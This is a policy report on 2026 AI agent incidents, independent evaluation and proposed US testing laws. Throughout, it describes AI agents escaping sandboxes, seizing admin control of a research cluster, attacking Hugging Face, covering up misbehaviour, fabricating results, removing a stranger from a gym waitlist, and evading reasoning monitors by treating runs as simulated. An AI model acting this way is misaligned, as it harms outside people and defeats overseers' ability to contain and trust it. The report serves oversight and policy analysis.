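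Searching for old breaches is also expensive. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could do this. In *Never bring a knife to a gunfight*, Harvey and Youssef interviewed Germaine Tan Shu Ting of the security company Darktrace, who asked whether similar incidents were happening elsewhere and answered, "We will never know." This is a little too pessimistic, since Hugging Face spotted its own intruder, but the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

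METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that AI agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies often rely on AI to monitor AI, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). He testified on the same day as Kokotajlo, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers patterns across the industry as well as the Hugging Face attack.

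Anthropic's experiments showed that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. These monitors caught the other breaches, and Anthropic says its separate live monitors, which can block actions, catch such behaviour reliably.

### Does competition shorten testing?

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said AI was improving quickly and nobody knew whether the problem of controlling it would be solved in time "if we keep racing", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Kokotajlo also describes a race between the two companies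 and says he left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

Both men know the companies from the inside, so their views deserve some weight. But they are describing the general pace of development, not the time spent testing each model. Better evidence would be how many weeks each developer spent testing successive releases and whether it cut any planned tests to meet a launch date.

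There is some evidence against the argument. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release. OpenAI has also said that the industry hasn't solved enough safety problems to keep advancing at the fastest possible rate for much longer, according to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Reports New AI Safety Concerns*. However, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked someone. And if competition were the problem, one would expect roughly this behavior, where a company publicly says it wants a slower pace but doesn't slow down for long by itself. Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack has made an agreement between American developers more likely, which would ease the competitive pressure.

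### How far to trust the incident counts

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models and a good deal of private information. The incidents include sandbox escapes and attempts to cover up misbehaviour, but also fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all 44 were therefore failures of containment. The count is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one company, but we can't work out how common the problem is without the number of tasks that went normally.

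Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. The figure covers actions in testing and real use that independent evaluators would consider problematic. It includes failed attempts and rests largely on unnamed sources. Some of the incidents came from tests that resemble red-teaming, and most are not known to have done harm.

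Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a set of adversarial tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The tests gave it no other way to complete the task. At that rate, two million runs would produce 30,000 attempts, so a total of tens of thousands of incidents may be less surprising than it sounds. The total also depends heavily on what investigators count as an incident. The first stage of Anthropic's own search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, while the full search ended with four serious breaches.

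The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, tracks AI behaviour outside the laboratory. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 so far in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one case, a personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The observatory collects its cases from posts on X, so it certainly misses many. The July increase is hard to interpret because more people were using agents, and because the Hugging Face news may have made them more likely to report odd behaviour.

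These counts all use different definitions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) noted in August that the industry had no standard way to report such failures. Until it has one, adding the counts together or inferring a trend from them would be a mistake.

### The case for expecting fewer

Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, told Axios that the summer's breaches were "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". His view has considerable merit, since the models were running with protections off and Anthropic's didn't have to break out. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating UK AISI's 10 bad runs in 122 as a failure rate for products people can buy.

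Released products may do much better. Anthropic tested its claim that ordinary safeguards would have stopped its July incidents and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three. OpenAI claims that its production set-up reduces attacks a hundredfold, but it hasn't given the starting rate. Newer Claude models also misbehave less often than Mythos 5 did. Some OpenAI staff reportedly regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, but according to The Free Press Journal, other executives and researchers have limited confidence that they can prevent all such behaviour.

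Anthropic has since partly withdrawn its version of the argument. In July it described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test rather than in the model's inclinations. In September it admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newer research model may also have stopped in July by luck, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

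Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented every incident. Both explanations can be right, since each breach required a human mistake and a model that recklessly exploited it. Developers can reduce the mistakes fairly quickly, but changing how models behave is slower and less certain, so better test environments may not solve the whole problem.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was fair at the time, but Meta and Google have since reported similar incidents. The evidence on misuse safeguards varies more by company. FAR.AI found some safeguards much harder to break than others, although GAO got past them on all four platforms it tried. It is reasonable to expect fewer failures from the best-protected products, but much harder to justify expecting that of the whole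 industry.

### A separate forecast about software flaws

Some of the most alarming predictions don't depend on any AI safeguard failing. In October, seven cybersecurity professionals spoke to Reuters about the many software flaws that AI is helping to uncover. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* concludes that more disruption is almost certain. That week, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the discovery of weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web. Some operators shut down their own sites, fearing that hackers would break in before they could install a fix.

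VulnCheck, a threat intelligence company, found that the number of newly discovered flaws had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. Attackers can now turn a flaw into a working exploit in hours, where an experienced professional once needed weeks or months. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told Reuters that every week for a couple of years would feel as if "the sky is falling".

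American and British officials had made a similar forecast in August. Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said at a panel that he expected "a really, really rocky road" before AI improves defences (Miller, 2026, *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*). He blamed years of underinvestment for the backlog of flaws.

Later that month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter warning that time to strengthen cyber defences was limited, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated as models improved. Professional Security's *Business names sign cyber warning* reports that they pointed to old bugs, unpatched software and under-resourced security teams.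 AJ Thompson of the IT services firm Northdoor complained that AI companies were telling everyone to padlock the stable door while announcing they were about to open it. The weaknesses listed in the letter are real, but its signatories included companies that build the models and companies that sell protection against attacks, so it is not independent evidence of how soon the attacks will come.

The experts in the Reuters article disagreed about whether more flaws would lead to more successful attacks. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, said the bugs AI finds tend to be exotic and difficult to exploit. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode also doubted that successful attacks would automatically rise with the number of disclosed flaws. The PHP case gave them some early support. A day after the outages began, the threat intelligence firm Hunt.io had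 seen aggressive attempts to exploit the flaw, but the criminals it tracked did not seem to have a working tool. Prince had heard anecdotally of some break-ins.

Stricter testing of AI models before release would do fairly little to prevent outages like these. Many people search for flaws legitimately, and a model with perfect safeguards would still help them. Good safeguards can keep the best tools from criminals for a while, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term but think it could later shift to defenders if governments and companies invest in software that is easier to secure and faster to fix.

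## Independent testing and what the companies have proposed

Several of the most important safety claims of 2026 came from the companies with the most to lose if the claims were wrong. For example, OpenAI said its production set-up cut its models' attacks a hundredfold, and Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. Outsiders would need far more access than customers get to check such claims. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

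### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator should get the model both with and without its misuse safeguards, and run the same tasks on each version. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 3% with them. An evaluator who saw only the protected version couldn't tell whether the model was weak or was strong but protected by a good classifier, which matters because a strong model becomes dangerous as soon as someone finds a jailbreak. Testing only the unprotected version might lead the evaluator to overstate the risk of a product that is reasonably safe.

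Evaluators also need to know how the safeguards work, including what the classifiers screen, which customers are exempt and which version will ship. Otherwise they spend much of their time working this out and may never attack the weakest part. Criminals can keep trying for months and a tester may have only weeks, so knowing the design makes up for some of the missing time. But criminals don't get the design, so giving it to testers can make the safeguards look somewhat worse than they are. Ideally, one team would attack with the design and another without it. If only the informed team succeeds, the safeguards depend on secrecy, and the developer should worry about leaks.

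The time before release has to cover repairs as well as testing. UK AISI needs a month or more for a model that triggers all its tiers of testing, and Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to build the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. If testing the repair takes another week, an evaluator should get the model about two months before launch. If the evaluator reports a serious fault the day before launch, the developer has to choose between an expensive delay and a release it knows is unsafe.

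An evaluator needs to search all of a model's logs, including those from the company's own staff, to find out what the model did when nobody was testing it. If a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 internal sessions, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and a sample that the developer picked could easily be worse.

If the developer can block publication, the public mostly sees good results. For example, if ten teams each review a model and five find serious problems, the developer could release only the other five reviews and appear to have a perfect record. Announcing every review beforehand would help a little, since people would notice if a report never came out.

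*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned that private evaluators have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Paying the full fee in advance secures the evaluator's pay for the current review but not for future ones, so it would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator.

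Anthropic has published a similar list. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Expertise includes being able to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model was only pretending to behave well. The list doesn't include time for testing before release, though this matters less for evaluators who work inside the company all year.

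### Anthropic's offers and the METR team

On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic offered to give selected government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the testers, and the company would provide "a significant compute allocation" (computing power) for the government's tests and research. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.

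The offers would meet some of the requirements above, notably by giving officials the safeguards as well as the model. But they leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. Early access applies to models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic doesn't say who decides which models qualify. It doesn't specify an amount of time, staff or computing power. It also doesn't promise to delay a release until the government has finished, or to act on the findings.

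Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much stricter rules in an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. The rules would apply equally to Anthropic and its competitors, but only if Congress passed them.

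In September, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic would voluntarily give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require other frontier developers to grant the same access.

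Anthropic has done much of this. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it keeps the redacted material secret.

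Excluding architecture could matter more than it seems. If a developer redesigned a model to write out less of its reasoning, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the redesign might trust those monitors too much. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work with its rivals. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. But an evaluator who doesn't know about an architectural feature wouldn't know to ask about it.

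Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and freedom than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier, between SecureBio's and METR's, will be able to publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Until it does so, the restrictions will make a favourable report from SecureBio weaker evidence than one from METR.

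In November, Amodei returned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that a law contain at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

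### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's September essay the same day. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, because OpenAI gives the evaluators only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator with access for one agreed purpose may have to ask before looking into something odd, which an employee can usually do without asking.

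The pilot could still find a good deal. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

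Apollo's access includes training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. Checkpoints let an evaluator see when a behaviour appeared. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents had probed their test infrastructure increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the internal research model, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. An outside team with access to the checkpoints might have noticed this before the model was finished.

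OpenAI's rules on what Apollo can publish stop short of a veto but are stricter than Anthropic's rules for METR. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

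The rule about employees is defensible because people misremember things and a formal confirmation puts the company on record. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during an important run. If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, not what the claim was. Evaluators with full access to logs would have this problem much less often.

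CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, apparently more than they ended up with, because they feared losing trade secrets. It also reports that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

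### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and published a paper proposing safety cases before frontier training runs continue. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases come from safety-critical industries and normally support a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's proposal would require one earlier, during training. This makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a safety case for release would not have covered it.

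For example, a developer might argue that if a run continues for another month, the model will either stay inside its sandbox or be stopped by staff before it does serious harm. That claim depends on the sandbox, the monitors and the shutdown system. Suppose the developer estimates from tests that there is a 5% chance that the model gets out during the month, a 10% chance that the monitors miss it and a 10% chance that the shutdown fails. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is 5% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1%.

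But the risk could approach 5% if a model that escapes its sandbox also takes control of the systems meant to stop it. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July.

Writing a safety case can be useful because the developer must produce evidence for each part. When an OpenAI model contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitors worked but the automatic shutdown didn't. A safety case that relied on the shutdown should have included a realistic drill, which would probably have exposed the fault. A safety case might have done less to prevent the July attack, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand and could have cited those tests without anyone realising that agents could get out through the package service.

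How much a safety case would constrain OpenAI depends on who judges it. If the company both writes and approves it, a team under pressure to resume training can probably convince itself that the argument is good enough. OpenAI says its embedded evaluators will complement its safety cases, and Apollo's four claims look a lot like parts of one. But evaluators have much less power if they can comment on a safety case but can't stop a training run.

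### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have signed a voluntary White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Signing is only a promise to let outsiders test, which is much weaker than having an outside team already working inside the company. Google DeepMind also has specialist teams that attack its models, but those tests are internal. UA.News doesn't list Microsoft as a signatory. Microsoft has worked with Anthropic, Amazon and Google on rating the severity of jailbreaks, which helps companies respond to test results but doesn't require anyone to run a test.

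Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from a developer's own tests.

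The table separates what the companies had done by late November 2026 from what they had promised or proposed.

| Company | Done | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | gave six METR staff employee-like access; began an outside review of part of its risk report | early government access, with staff and computing power for testers; a law requiring tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
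| OpenAI | signed agreements with four evaluators | employee-like access; safety cases before training continues; mandatory national rules |
| Google, Meta and xAI | signed the White House agreement | independent evaluations |

Even the completed steps mostly concern access. By then, neither the METR team nor OpenAI's four evaluators had been in place long enough for anyone to tell whether the arrangements change what a company releases.

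### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outside testers can cause the failures they are supposed to prevent. A contractor's misconfigured test environment was involved in several of the 2026 breaches, and each additional company that handles an unprotected model adds risk. But much of an evaluator's work carries little of this risk. Evaluators can read logs and interview staff without risking a break-in, and METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's own computers and tools.

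Accrediting organisations that run hacking tests would probably help. An accrediting body could check a tester's isolation, monitoring and shutdown procedures before the tester handles a dangerous model, and suspend it after a serious failure. The body could also warn a contractor's other clients when one client finds a fault. The main drawback is that strict standards could leave very few approved testers, at least at first.

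*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, as a precedent for standard tests by outsiders. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because they value strong ratings. However, car buyers care about their own safety, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are usually strangers to the customer who bought access to the model. Good ratings may therefore do less to increase sales of AI subscriptions than of cars, and voluntary participation may need more help from governments or insurers.

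Evaluators also depend on developers for access. CNA reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Even an evaluator with no financial interest might soften a report to avoid losing access. A multi-year contract that the developer can't end over an unfavourable finding would reduce this pressure, as would a law that let someone else choose the evaluator. METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions also helps, but much less if Anthropic can decline to invite METR back.

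In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people who have to read internal reports and also design their own tests will leave a lot unread.

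A small team of evaluators can detect repeated lapses, though Krell is right that it can't check everything. If evaluators examined a random 10% of a company's safety decisions, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20 careless decisions, but only a 10% chance of examining a single disastrous one. The failures of 2026 included both kinds. Missing or weak monitoring affected many test runs, so a small team might well have noticed it. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a run continue was a single judgement by on-call staff, and outsiders would have needed to be watching that run that day to catch it.

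Evaluators can improve these odds by focusing on the most dangerous decisions, such as restarting a test after a security incident. They can also use AI to read more material, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack, though the model they used made mistakes. Hiring more people would also help, but METR is now embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, which suggests that qualified evaluators are scarce. If METR consistently overlooks a type of problem, both companies may miss it too.

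Investigating incidents is more manageable for a small organisation because investigators know roughly where to look. METR and Redwood's six-day review uncovered a lot about why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did, even though the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards. METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Aviation, which Amodei uses as his model for testing, already has independent investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the agency that certifies aircraft. An AI equivalent would need the power to set its own scope and to make companies keep their logs, since Anthropic could find its January breach in August only because it still had the transcripts.

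Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, raised a different objection on 17 November. According to MeriTalk, he argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances probably matter for only some tests. An evaluator doesn't need a clearance to discover that an old jailbreak still works or that a sandbox has an internet connection. But evaluators would need to know which power grid weaknesses most worry intelligence agencies to easily test whether a model would find them.

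Government testers are the obvious choice for that work, and the developer doesn't pay them. But they can make mistakes too. In July, UK AISI's agents acted against real people on the open internet. Government testers may also be unable to publish findings that involve classified information. It would be sensible for them to handle the classified questions while private evaluators check the safeguards and logs and publish as much as they can.

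## United States: voluntary tests and bills to require them

Gottheimer argued in November 2026 that private evaluators can't replace government reviews. At the time, federal law didn't require developers to accept either kind of review. Federal testing was voluntary and depended on agreements with individual companies, an executive order and an accord. Several bills in Congress would require some form of testing.

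### How federal testing works now

In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before public release. Its predecessor had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. TechTarget reports that the new partnerships allow information sharing, voluntary improvements and tests with other agencies, some in classified environments. The Trump administration had dropped AI security reviews but reconsidered after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. TechTarget says CAISI's testing standards and its criteria for a serious threat remain unclear. Without clear standards, neither developers nor the public can tell what passing a CAISI test means.

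President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. In late May, the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary system for government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

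Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. The period isn't tied to public release, so if partners get the model a month before everyone else, officials could have it two months before the public does.

The order does not require safeguard testing and sets no consequence for a bad result. It also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licensing or approval system. But that restriction applies to only one section, and the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

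The agencies finished the testing framework on time, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before a frontier model reaches the wider public, the tests measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Companies still choose whether to take part, and officials were discussing next steps when the framework was announced in early August.

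On 29 September, Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

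| | CAISI agreements | June order and August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | frontier models from the companies that signed | models above the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, if the developer takes part | those of the six companies that signed |
| Who tests | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | federal agencies | internal and external auditors |
| What they test | mainly cybersecurity threats | hacking ability | safety in general |
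| Safeguards | sometimes; CAISI tested Fable 5's, according to Anthropic | no requirement | up to the auditors |
| After a bad result | voluntary improvements | no set consequence | no legal penalty |

The lack of a required safeguard test is a serious gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they should score about the same on a test of hacking ability with the safeguards off. That score wouldn't show whether Fable 5's classifiers make it safe enough for the public. CAISI could test the classifiers under its own agreements, as it apparently did in June, but neither CAISI nor the developer has to arrange such a test before every release.

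### The American AI Security Act, clause by clause

On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced his own bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

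Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. This information would make access to the model much more useful, because reviewers could concentrate on whatever the developer hadn't tested.

The rule on modifications is sensible, since new tools or further training can make a released model more dangerous. But the regulations would have to define "substantial" carefully. If Anthropic's new classifier for the technique Amazon reported had counted as a substantial modification, a review might have delayed the repair by a month or more while the known bypass still worked. Developers should probably release urgent safeguard repairs immediately and have them reviewed afterwards.

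NSA reviewers would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The executive order's benchmark is narrower and covers only hacking. But a review of what a model can do need not include trying to defeat its safeguards. The developer would have to submit its own safety tests, and Commerce could use the regulations to make the NSA check them.

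**The 30-day review.** The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend a review only once. Thirty days is tight for a thorough test. Testing, a repair and a retest would take two months, so the extended review is closer to the time needed.

Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. This would make them closer to conditions than to advice, which is the bill's most important difference from the voluntary system. The NSA could recommend anything from a better classifier to limiting the model to vetted customers. A recommendation that no classifier or vetting scheme could satisfy would in effect stop the release.

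If the government misses the review deadline, the developer may release the model. This prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was short of staff. A developer could also exploit the rule by handing over documents slowly, so the regulations should start the review period only when the NSA has everything it needs.

The bill is aimed at models headed for release, so even a perfect review probably wouldn't have covered the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, either internally or externally (ARI, 2026). Checks before internal use would have been more relevant to the Hugging Face attack, though they would have to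 come before the hacking tests themselves.

### One imagined model, two routes

Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and plans to give it to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 45. The model is good enough at hacking to qualify for both systems.

On the voluntary route, the developer offers the government access on day 0. On day 25, officials find that the model can take over a simulated power company's network without human help, and they tell the developer, which replies that its classifier would stop customers from using this ability. Officials haven't tested the classifier and have doubts, but the developer releases the model to the partners on day 30 and to the public on day 45.

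Under the bill, the NSA would make the same discovery on the same day and extend the review so it could attack the classifier. On day 55, it would recommend that the developer block a type of request the classifier misses. The developer would take three weeks to retrain and test the classifier, then release the model on day 76, a month later than planned.

If the developer had agreed with the officials' doubts, it might have made the same repair under either system. The systems differ most when the developer disagrees or doesn't want a test at all.

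| What happens | Voluntary route | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't want a review | it releases the model untested by the government | it can't lawfully release the model |
| The developer rejects the findings | it can release on day 45 | it generally has to carry out the recommendations first |
| The government needs longer than 60 days | the developer can release on day 45 anyway | the developer can release once the deadline has passed |
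| The main danger is help with biological weapons | the order's benchmark doesn't measure it | the NSA reviews it |

Voluntary testing can have consequences that the table doesn't show. The government could respond to an alarming result with export controls, as it did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. That possibility might make a developer more willing to follow officials' advice, or less willing to show them the model. Withholding the model is poor protection, though, because officials can hear about problems from other companies, as they did with the Fable 5 bypass.

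### The response to the GAO test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the GAO investigation in which four chatbots produced plans for violent attacks. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one of her first hearings will examine AI risks and ways to improve safety. Hassan also called for legislation and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

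She had supported that idea since at least December 2024, when she co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill, which never became law, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws, it would also have required developers to follow red-teaming standards and banned the release of risky models.

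The GAO's findings support mandatory safeguard tests better than they support Gottheimer's bill. The investigators obtained plans involving explosives, firearms and drones. None of these is a cyberattack or a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, so they seem to fall outside what the NSA would have to examine. The investigators also got past the safeguards, a failure that a review limited to capabilities could miss. If Hassan wants a law that would catch what the GAO found, the law should require testers to attack the finished product and should cover conventional violence.

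The GAO also said AI took hours to complete plans that could have taken weeks or months. The GAO's test had no controlled comparison, and Hassan's hearing would be a good opportunity to ask for one. That comparison would help Congress decide whether conventional attacks deserve a full government review or just a routine safeguard test.

### Competing bills in Congress

By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three other serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

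The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is the strictest bill on release because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their view is hard to reconcile with the June order's rejection of licensing, although the Fable 5 episode gives it some support. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

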